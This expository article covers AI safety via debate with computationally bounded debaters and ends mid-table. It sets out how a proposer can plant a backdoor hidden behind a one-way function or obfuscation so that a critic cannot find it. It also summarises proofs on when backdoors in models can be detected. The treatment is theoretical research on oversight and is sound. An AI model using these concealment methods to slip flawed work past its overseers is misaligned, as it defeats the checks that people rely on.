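# Finding a backdoor and showing that a proposal is unsafe in debate between computationally bounded AI systems

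## Debate between AI systems with limited computing power

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question or a piece of work in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and the judge's verdict is the training signal for both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

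In a debate between AI systems, a bad proposal should lose because the opponent points out its flaw. This assumes that the opponent can find the flaw, but no real AI system can search without limit. Most of what researchers know about when the assumption holds comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A debater is computationally bounded if it can do only a feasible amount of computation. Theorists usually define this as a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of length n, rather than 2ⁿ.

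The proposer is the debater that puts forward and defends an answer, a plan or a program, and the critic is the one that argues against it.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version of the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
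4. The judge reads the debate and decides which debater has won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. One model can play both sides during training (self-play). After training, the system can answer without a debate.

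Debate is meant for work that people can neither do nor rate. People can train a system by demonstration if they can do the task themselves, or by rating its attempts if they can recognise a good result. Neither is possible when a result has a defect too subtle for the judge to notice. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the game of Go. Only a player about as strong as AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, can tell whether one of its moves is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a move of its own, the first copy can reply, and so on to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score.

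The judge sees very little of the whole argument. In another of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday, and the proposer names Alaska while the critic names Bali. The proposer objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the critic answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater discusses beaches, temperatures or other destinations. The complete case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters play well, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

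All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a model that lies will lose more often than one that tells the truth, and training will push both debaters towards honesty. They add that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" reports a first test using images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, committed to a label and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw six pixels in all. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. However, the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and they chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full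 access to the judge, which is a lot of search for such a small game. The experiment is therefore evidence about weak judges but has little bearing on weak debaters.

### What debaters with unlimited computing power can settle

Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which uses three classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding it may take far longer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example, the question of whether some choice of values makes a given logical formula true. Those values are the witness, and a computer can check them by putting them into the formula. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer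 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

A judge who answers questions alone can handle problems in P, and a judge who checks evidence from a single AI system can handle problems in NP. A critic extends the range further. Write q for the question, x for the proposer's statement, y for the critic's reply and H for the judge's procedure, which gives 1 if the judge sides with the proposer. The proposer can be sure of winning if

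∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is a statement x such that the judge sides with the proposer whatever the critic replies. Every further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". The theorem concerns debates in which the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question: for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines. A textbook result turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this alternating form, and the formula is true exactly when the proposer has a winning strategy.

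Irving and colleagues show the mechanism at work on the problem of counting the prime numbers below some limit. The proposer states the total and also the count for each half of the range. If the total is false and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must be false too. The critic names a false half, the proposer splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains. Take the numbers from 0 to 15, which include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and a proposer that claims seven:

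| Range in dispute | Claimed count | True count | Proposer's split | Half the critic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The proposer now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Over the whole debate, the judge has done four additions and checked one number. If the proposer had said six at the start, the critic would have had no winning reply.

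For numbers of up to n binary digits there are 2ⁿ candidates but only n rounds of halving, so the judge's work stays small. The critic has far more work, because in the first round it must know which half has the false count, and to find out it must count the primes in a range half as large as the original. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With n = 200, the debate lasts 200 rounds, but the counting takes about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

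Suppose the critic cannot count and picks a half at random each time, while the proposer knows the true counts and has put its error in a single place. The critic then picks the half containing the error every time with probability 1 in 2²⁰⁰.

### Limits on the judge and limits on the debaters

The theorem assumes a judge who has limited ability but makes no mistakes, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy, since they do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the assumption explicit by giving the debaters and the judge separate time limits. In the original model, the judge's limit is polynomial and the debaters have none, so the honest debater may need an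 exponential number of computation steps.

Debate was designed to work with a weak judge, and in theory it does so very well. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem that polynomial-length debates can decide, the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the debate's record. The judge's mistakes are a harder problem. Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many wrong answers in a system that learns from debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that a debater can steer a human judge by how it frames true evidence. Debate may also help people who are unsure, since in the experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who began with low confidence gained more from a debate than the others.

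None of this affects the critic's difficulty in the prime-counting debate. Even a judge who never errs or tires cannot rule against the proposer because of one wrong number if the critic has not reached that number. To study this difficulty separately, one can assume that the judge decides short, simple claims correctly and ask what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Bounded debaters of equal strength

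Debaters then generally cannot play optimally. Lechner and colleagues point out that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it, and they doubt that greater intelligence will remove this obstacle. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard view about physics and computing, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that could be built. Theorists do not expect such computers to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP) in a feasible time, let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues suggest that an AI system that appears to solve NP-hard problems has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in practice. A proposer trying to hide something may produce a case without those regularities.

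Debate also needs opponents of similar strength. Irving and colleagues note that a proposer much stronger than its critic may be able to tell lies that the critic cannot refute, and they recommend using the same model on both sides. The debaters still have different tasks, since the proposer has to construct something and the critic has to search it for flaws. Equal ability therefore settles the debate in favour of the truth only if the search is not much harder than the construction. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras say the earlier theory leaves open whether limits on computing power give the dishonest debater an advantage.

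Irving and colleagues consider letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Deliberate lies would then be "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater with unlimited computing power could always work out how to expose a lie it knew about, but a bounded critic may know that the proposal is bad and be unable to demonstrate this to the judge.

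In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how their expectations changed after they tried debate with human debaters and judges. They had always assumed that real debaters would have limited computing power, but hoped that a capable model would have compact ways of thinking about a problem and could unpack just the parts the judge needed to see, even if the full argument in terms people understand was exponentially long. They came to think this was too optimistic, chiefly because of obfuscated arguments, which both debaters can know are wrong even though neither can feasibly find the wrong step. They conclude that if the honest debater is bounded, we can essentially trust only what that debater has enough computing power to verify. In complexity theory terms, polynomial-time debaters let the judge decide at most the problems in the class MA, in which a checker that may use random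 choices, and may occasionally err, verifies a written proof in polynomial time. MA is closely related to NP, and theorists believe it is far smaller than PSPACE.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the same history: the 2018 rules work for unbounded debaters, and Barnes's analysis showed that the existing rules would fail between equally powerful but bounded debaters. Later work has changed the rules to recover part of what debate loses when the debaters are bounded.

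### A program that may contain a backdoor

In one example, a proposer submits a large program, and a judge who cannot read all of it must accept or reject it. The program may contain a backdoor, which is a deliberately planted flaw that stays harmless until a particular input or situation, called the trigger, occurs. For instance, the program might handle every password correctly except for one long string, which opens the system to anyone who types it. The critic receives the whole program and argues that the judge should reject it.

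Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about code should go when the critic has found a flaw. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying that the library does not behave as claimed. The proposer cites the documentation, and the critic answers that the system runs a different version. The judge can quickly check the version number without understanding the program. If the flaw is a backdoor, the trigger is similarly easy-to-check evidence, since the judge only has to run the program on it and observe the result.

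The proposal can also be a plan or a text. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored the laws did not notice. In a debate, an equally competent lawyer would argue against him. That lawyer would have a fair chance of finding the phrases, since they could read the whole statute and question anything suspicious. A backdoor in a program of a hundred thousand lines can be harder to find, because the harmful behaviour may depend on several innocent-looking pieces of code far apart, and on an input that no tester would ever try.

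A proposer that has planted a backdoor is like the proposer that knew all the prime counts and falsified one of them. It knows where the flaw is because it put it there, which gives it an advantage over the critic even if it has no more computing power. If the critic challenges lines at random, the proposer can defend nearly all of them truthfully.

If the critic finds no flaw, the outcome depends on the debate's rules. For systems already in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 to trust the proposer's output as long as the critic points out no flaw. Under that rule, the judge accepts a program with a backdoor that the critic cannot locate. The judge could instead reject any program that the critic calls suspicious, but a critic that wins by calling programs suspicious will do so for sound programs too.

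## Planting a flaw, locating it, pointing it out, and showing that one exists

A debater that "exhibits a flaw" in a program may be writing a program that contains a flaw, showing the judge the faulty line, or showing that there must be a faulty line somewhere. These tasks take very different amounts of work, so whether exhibiting a flaw is easier than finding one can depend on which task is meant.

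Let P be a proposal, such as a program, and let w be a possible witness to a flaw in P, such as an input on which the program might fail. Let R(P, w) = 1 if w is a witness to a flaw in P, and 0 otherwise. As in the definition of NP, the judge must be able to compute R in polynomial time, and the length of w must be at most polynomial in the length of P. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call such a relation an NP-relation.

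### Four tasks and a claim of ignorance

With this notation, four tasks can be kept apart:

1. Planting: producing P together with a w such that R(P, w) = 1.
2. Locating: finding such a w when given only P.
3. Pointing out: presenting w to a judge, who computes R(P, w).
4. Showing existence: convincing the judge that some w with R(P, w) = 1 exists, without giving it.

A critic can also make a fifth claim, that the judge should reject P because nobody present could tell whether any such w exists.

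Pointing out a flaw takes little computation by definition, because R is quick to compute, but the critic must already have w. A critic that can only guess which of the proposer's statements is false, like the one in Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has no w to present.

Showing that a flaw exists requires evidence e that the judge can check quickly, and no evidence may pass the check when P is sound. The witness w can always serve as e, so showing that a flaw exists is never harder than locating w and pointing it out, and it is sometimes far easier.

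### The number 91

Let P be the claim that 91 is prime. A witness to a flaw in P is a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, and the judge computes R by division.

A proposer can plant a flaw by multiplying 7 by 13 and claiming that the result, 91, is prime. A critic that sees only 91 can locate the flaw by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn, and can point it out by naming the factor 7.

The critic can also show that a factor exists without looking for one. According to Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would therefore leave remainder 1. The critic does not have to write out 2⁹⁰, since it can square repeatedly and keep only the remainder each time:

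| Power of 2 | 2¹ | 2² | 2⁴ | 2⁸ | 2¹⁶ | 2³² | 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 91 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 74 | 16 |

Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves the same remainder as dividing 16 × 16 × 74 × 4 by 91. That remainder is 64. If 91 were prime, it would be 1, so 91 is not prime. The judge can repeat the calculation, which never involves dividing 91 by a possible factor.

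With a number as small as 91, one more step does produce a factor, because 64 − 1 = 63, which shares the factor 7 with 91. This step almost always fails when n is the product of two large primes chosen at random.

In this test, a remainder other than 1 proves that a factor exists, but a remainder of 1 does not prove that the number is prime. For example, 2³⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341, even though 341 = 11 × 31. Other tests determine in polynomial time whether a factor exists.

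### Large numbers

Now let n be the product of two primes of 300 digits each, and let P be the claim that n is prime. About one in 690 numbers of that length is prime, so a proposer that tests random ones will need roughly 1,400 tests to find two primes. It then multiplies them. The costs for 91 and for n compare as follows:

| Task | n = 91 | n = product of two 300-digit primes |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | One multiplication | About 1,400 primality tests and one multiplication |
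| Locating | Four trial divisions | No efficient classical method known |
| Pointing out | One division | One division |
| Showing existence | Six squarings, three multiplications | About 2,000 squarings and at most 2,000 multiplications |

Trial division could take about 10³⁰⁰ steps. Mathematicians have much better methods, but none that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could factor n efficiently.

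As the table shows, whether exhibiting a flaw is easier than locating it depends on what "exhibiting" means. If it means planting the flaw, exhibiting is far easier, but this helps only the proposer. If it means pointing the flaw out, the critic has to locate it first and so gains no advantage. If it means showing that the flaw exists, the critic can win the debate without knowing a factor.

The proposer also has to choose its number carefully. Two thirds of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 3, so most false claims that a number is prime are easy to expose. The proposer therefore needs a way to generate hard cases together with their witnesses.

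*Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2019) explains that planting a witness that is hard to locate is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no efficient method finds any input with the same output, except with very small probability. Given such a function, one can choose a random x and publish f(x), with x as the hidden witness. Conversely, if a procedure uses random bits to produce a hard P along with its witness w, the function from those bits to P must be one-way, because anyone who could recover suitable bits could rerun the procedure and read off a witness.

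The gap between planting and locating can also vary within a single type of problem. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) studies logical formulas made of short conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false". The planter fixes the values of all n variables, then draws random conditions that depend on those values, so each condition is a clue to them. About n log n conditions are enough to make the planted values the only solution, but known efficient algorithms may need around n^(k/2) conditions to find them, where each condition contains k variables. For n = 1,000 and k = 4, ignoring constant factors, that is about 7,000 conditions compared with a million. The planter can make the search harder or easier by changing the proportions of different kinds of condition.

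### Knowing that a flaw exists without knowing where

A critic that can recognise flawed proposals can sometimes use that ability to find the flaw. Suppose the critic can tell whether any logical formula has a solution. Given a formula that has one, it can set the first variable to true and ask whether the remaining formula still has a solution. If so, it keeps that value, and otherwise it sets the variable to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable, and has a whole solution after one question per variable.

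The same approach would work for factoring if the critic could ask about part of the range. A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so for 91 the critic would search between 2 and 9. It would ask whether there is a factor between 2 and 5 (no), then between 6 and 7 (yes), then whether 6 is a factor (no), which leaves 7. Finding a 300-digit factor this way would take about 1,000 questions. But Fermat's test covers all possible factors at once and can't be restricted to a range such as 2 to 5.

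The difference between the two cases therefore depends on whether the critic can show that a flaw exists in parts of the proposal as well as in the whole. Bellare and Goldwasser (1991), in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, note that for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, the ability to decide whether a solution exists is always enough to find one. They also construct a problem in NP for which it is not enough, even with a correct answer to every question about existence. Their construction relies on the unproved assumption that deterministic and non-deterministic machines differ in what they can do in double exponential time.

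There are also search problems in which every instance is known to have a witness. Complexity theorists call this class TFNP. It includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one may be hard. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that such a guarantee does not make the search easier in general. Leaving aside a technicality about input lengths, if NP has problems that are hard on average, then it has search problems that are hard on average even when every instance has a witness. A judge therefore should not expect a critic to be able to locate a flaw just because it has proved that one exists.

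### Four kinds of proposal

The gaps between the tasks are quite different for other proposals.

A proposer can plant a typing error in a 300-word text by changing one letter, and the critic can locate it by reading the text. Locating the error is not much harder than planting it, and the judge could do it too, so there is little need for a debate.

A program that gives wrong results on one input in a thousand is harder to check by reading, but random testing soon exposes the flaw. If a fraction ε of inputs fail, the probability that k random tests all miss the flaw is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1/1,000, this is about 5% after 3,000 tests and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. Each failing input is a witness that the flaw exists, even if nobody knows which line of code causes it. This assumes that the critic can recognise a wrong result.

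Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in their slides on doubly-efficient debate. One debater claims to have code that reverses Bitcoin's hash function, which scrambles data in a way that should be infeasible to undo. The other debater attaches a file of 256-bit inputs and predicts that the code will either run for more than an hour or fail on at least one of them. The code does not work, and the second debater wins.

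Random testing will almost certainly miss a backdoor that is triggered by only one secret 128-bit input. A machine running a billion billion tests a second would need about ten trillion years to try every input. Reading the code may be much quicker. If the program contains the secret input as plain text, a critic can find it and show it to the judge. But the program can instead store y = f(w), where w is the secret input and f is a one-way function, and misbehave whenever f(input) = y. The critic can then see the comparison in the code but still be unable to find w. Ordinary login programs check passwords in much the same way, so the comparison is not suspicious in itself.

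The notation breaks down when the harm depends on contested values. Suppose a plan for a reservoir would protect a city from drought but flood a village. The critic can locate the flooding on the first page of the plan, but whether it is a flaw depends on how much weight the judge gives to the villagers' homes, and two reasonable judges may disagree. There is then no agreed R. The difficulty is getting the judge to accept w as a witness rather than finding it, so results about one-way functions don't apply. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions the question of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, and warns that in such debates a misleading argument may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

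### Why ignorance is a weaker ground than existence

A critic who shows that w exists has shown that P has a flaw, but if the critic shows only that nobody present can tell whether w exists, P may still be sound. The two claims cannot both hold at once, because everyone present can tell that w exists once the critic has shown it.

Being unable to find a witness is also different from being unable to tell whether one exists. "Nobody here can find a nontrivial factor of n" is true if n is the product of two suitably large primes, but it is also true if n is prime, so the statement gives no reason to think that n has such a factor. However, a critic could not honestly claim not to know whether n has one, because a primality test would settle the question.

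With a small change to the program with the secret input, a bounded critic cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose that G turns 128 bits into 256, and that the program misbehaves on input x whenever G(x) equals a stored value y. One proposer picks a secret w and stores y = G(w), so its program has a backdoor. Another proposer stores 256 random bits. G has at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the probability that the second program has any trigger is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

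Anyone who could efficiently tell the two programs apart could also tell the generator's output from random bits, which is infeasible by assumption. The claim of ignorance is therefore true of both programs, although only one has a backdoor. A judge that accepts this claim as sufficient grounds for rejection will reject the harmless program too. The judge might also reject both programs because they contain a comparison with no stated purpose, but that is an objection to something visible in the code.

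Irving and colleagues recommend that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could win on any question by saying it is too hard. They give the example of a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. One debater says the game will take too long to resolve, and the two then play it out, one trying to win quickly and the other to delay. A win within 100 moves refutes the claim of ignorance.

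A critic's claim about a backdoor is not so easy to refute. A proposer that knows the trigger could prove the critic wrong by revealing it, but would then lose the debate. If the program is sound, the proposer would have to show that R(P, w) = 0 for every w, and there may be no short proof of this.

The judge also has trouble assessing a critic that finds nothing. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam describe a similar problem in a game devised by the logician Yuri Gurevich. A challenger produces a mathematical statement, and a solver wins if it finds a witness for the statement or if the statement is false. When the solver returns nothing, it wins only if no witness exists, and there may be no efficient way to check that.

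### What is proved and what is assumed

The calculations about 91 are proved, and so is the equivalence between the existence of one-way functions and the possibility of planting witnesses that are hard to locate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that factoring is hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ.

The converse is not known to hold. If P and NP differ, every efficient critic fails on some proposals, but a proposer may be unable to generate those proposals efficiently. Bogdanov and Trevisan call it a long-standing open question whether one-way functions can be based on the assumption that P ≠ NP, and review results showing that certain proof techniques cannot settle it.

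The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo distinguished five possible worlds according to which problems are hard. *The Observer World* (2026) restates their definitions, and the last column below applies them to debate:

| World | What holds in it | Consequence for a flaw with a checkable witness |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | An efficient critic can always locate it |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on nearly all instances that an efficient procedure generates | Some flaws are hard to locate, but a proposer has no reliable way to produce them |
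| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | A proposer can produce flaws that are hard to locate, but not together with their witnesses |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | A proposer can plant a flaw, know the witness and keep it out of the critic's reach |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | As in Minicrypt |

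In Pessiland, NP has problems that are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, so the proposer has no secret that helps it locate a flaw. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that TFNP also has problems that are hard on average in that world. There could then be proposals that everyone knows are flawed, although no one, including the proposer, can locate the flaw. A dishonest proposer therefore might not need one-way functions.

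In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, only some proposals can hide a flaw in this way. Typing errors in short texts, for example, are easy to find in all five worlds. These definitions concern how the work of finding a flaw grows as proposals get longer, so they do not determine how many hours a critic would need for a particular program of a hundred thousand lines. A proposer can exploit a one-way function only if the judge allows proposals complicated enough to contain one. Theorems on backdoor detection address how much difference such restrictions make.

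## How hard a planted backdoor can be to detect

A judge could accept only simpler kinds of program, or could have the critic assess each input as it arrives while the program is in use. Theorists have studied both options for machine learning models. In their work, an attacker (corresponding to the proposer) supplies a function that may contain a backdoor, and a defender (corresponding to the critic) tries to detect it.

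### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. All the functions come from a known class F, such as the decision trees up to a certain size. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
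2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but an input drawn from D may have at most a probability ε of being one on which they differ.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one.

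The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives and can test it on further inputs drawn from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender that guesses wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The game gives the defender the only input that could be the trigger, so the defender does not have to search for it. The defender must decide whether the function's output on that input matches the original function's, without seeing the original. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work had shown that detecting a backdoored model can be infeasible without a particular input to check.

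### Why the trigger has to be random

An attacker that could choose the trigger would always win. It would find two functions that agree on almost all inputs, call either one the original, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

It also matters that the attacker must choose the original function f before seeing x*. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker saw x* first, it could choose as its original the function that returns 1 at x*, and as its backdoored function one that returns 1 at some other random input. Whichever function it received, the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated random input on which the function returns 0, so it could only guess which function it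 had.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn from D. Suppose f returns 1 only at the input a, and D is uniform over 20-bit strings. The trigger is almost certainly not a, so f returns 0 on the trigger and f* must return 1. A defender that rejects whenever the answer is 1 therefore loses about one game in a million.

### Defenders with unlimited computing power

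When the defender has unlimited computing power, its ability to detect a backdoor depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because any single input can receive either value but no function returns 1 on two inputs. The class of all functions on 1,000 inputs has VC dimension 1,000. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

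Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can achieve is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, where d is the VC dimension. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is far below 1/d.

To see why the defender cannot do better, suppose D is uniform over d inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of values. The attacker picks a random pattern as f and flips its value at the trigger. The result is another random pattern in the class, so the defender learns nothing from it. This attack requires ε to be at least 1/d, but a variant still succeeds in some proportion of games when ε is smaller.

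To check an input, the defender tests the function it was given on random inputs, uses the results to predict what the original function would have answered on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the given function's answer. A known prediction method is wrong with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples. The prediction can also go wrong if some of the examples come from inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original. The defender therefore keeps m near 1/(5ε), so that at most one batch in five is likely to contain such an example. It then repeats the procedure with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

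For example, if d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each batch can contain about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. If ε is one in 10,000, each batch can contain only about 2,000 examples, and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

Christiano and colleagues explain that a backdoor this rare forces the attacker to choose a very "strange" function, and the defender finds a more normal one close to it. The defender can do this by retraining repeatedly. Picking a function at random, with probability falling exponentially with distance from the suspect one, works almost as well.

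### Defenders limited to polynomial time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence short of certainty, provided that ε is below 1 over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, which requires a polynomial-time procedure that can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a function that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs.

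Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning procedure to make its predictions. To limit the defender's losses to at most 1% of games, the proof uses about 920 rounds of learning and a majority vote.

Functions that can be defended efficiently against backdoors are not always efficiently learnable, at least in a model where every program can consult a shared table of random bits. The proof uses a class of 2ⁿ functions whose values come from different parts of the table. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and defence is trivial. No efficient procedure can learn these functions, because they are essentially random. Christiano and colleagues extend the example to functions whose value may be changed on one input. Backdoors are then possible,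 but the defender can check the function's description to see whether its input is the exception. They conjecture, but have not proved, that one-way functions would give a similar example made of ordinary programs that run efficiently.

Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to rewrite programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. Under these assumptions, every polynomial-time defender does at most negligibly better than guessing, even if the original and the backdoored function differ only at the trigger.

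The proof uses an intermediate version of the function that behaves exactly like the original, and obfuscation hides the difference in their code. The backdoored function differs from the intermediate version in a single answer, which looks like a coin toss to anyone without a secret key. A defender that could distinguish the original from the backdoored function could therefore break one of the cryptographic tools.

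A secret password that unlocks a program is a trigger that is hard to find but easy to check. In the circuit example, the defender has the trigger but still cannot recognise it, because it does not know the right answer. Detection is easier for a judge who can see for themselves that an answer is harmful, or for a defender who knows how the function was made. Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on these results, that a defender with the attacker's secret key could detect the trigger.

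It is unknown whether restricting circuits to a small depth would make efficient defence possible. Christiano and colleagues pose this as an open question for circuits of logarithmic depth, which cannot be learned efficiently if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

### Decision trees

For decision trees, the defender can succeed with very little computation. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of reaching a given leaf at depth k is 1/2ᵏ.

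Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The defender rejects if the input it receives reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. In an original tree, a random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth j in the original tree and depth k in the backdoored tree. The two paths check at most j + k bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^−(j+k) fraction of all inputs. They are allowed to disagree on at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ fraction, so j + k must be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, j is almost certainly below 20. So k is above 20, and the defender rejects.

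This defence takes no more time than running the tree once and needs no examples. Every learning procedure for such trees needs many examples, and Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient procedure that learns them from random examples alone. Defence is therefore easier than learning for this class, although the theorem covers only the case where all inputs are equally likely.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it examines how the function computes its answer, as this one does. They show how such a defence can fail with an example found by Thomas Read, a logical formula that differs from a simple two-variable formula on just one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so checking individual gates for rare inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. In a logically equivalent version, a single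 component is true only about once in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, which does reveal it. A mechanistic defence may therefore need to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

### Detecting a backdoor before the program runs

A critic in a debate usually has to assess a program before anyone uses it, with no candidate trigger to examine. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study this harder task in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that turns a refusal into an approval when the application is changed slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. If the bank tests the model's accuracy on random applications, it will almost certainly miss the backdoor.

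Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. They prove two theorems, which differ in how much the detector can see:

| What the detector sees | Models covered | Assumption | What is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs on inputs of the detector's choice | Any model | One-way functions exist | Finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original |
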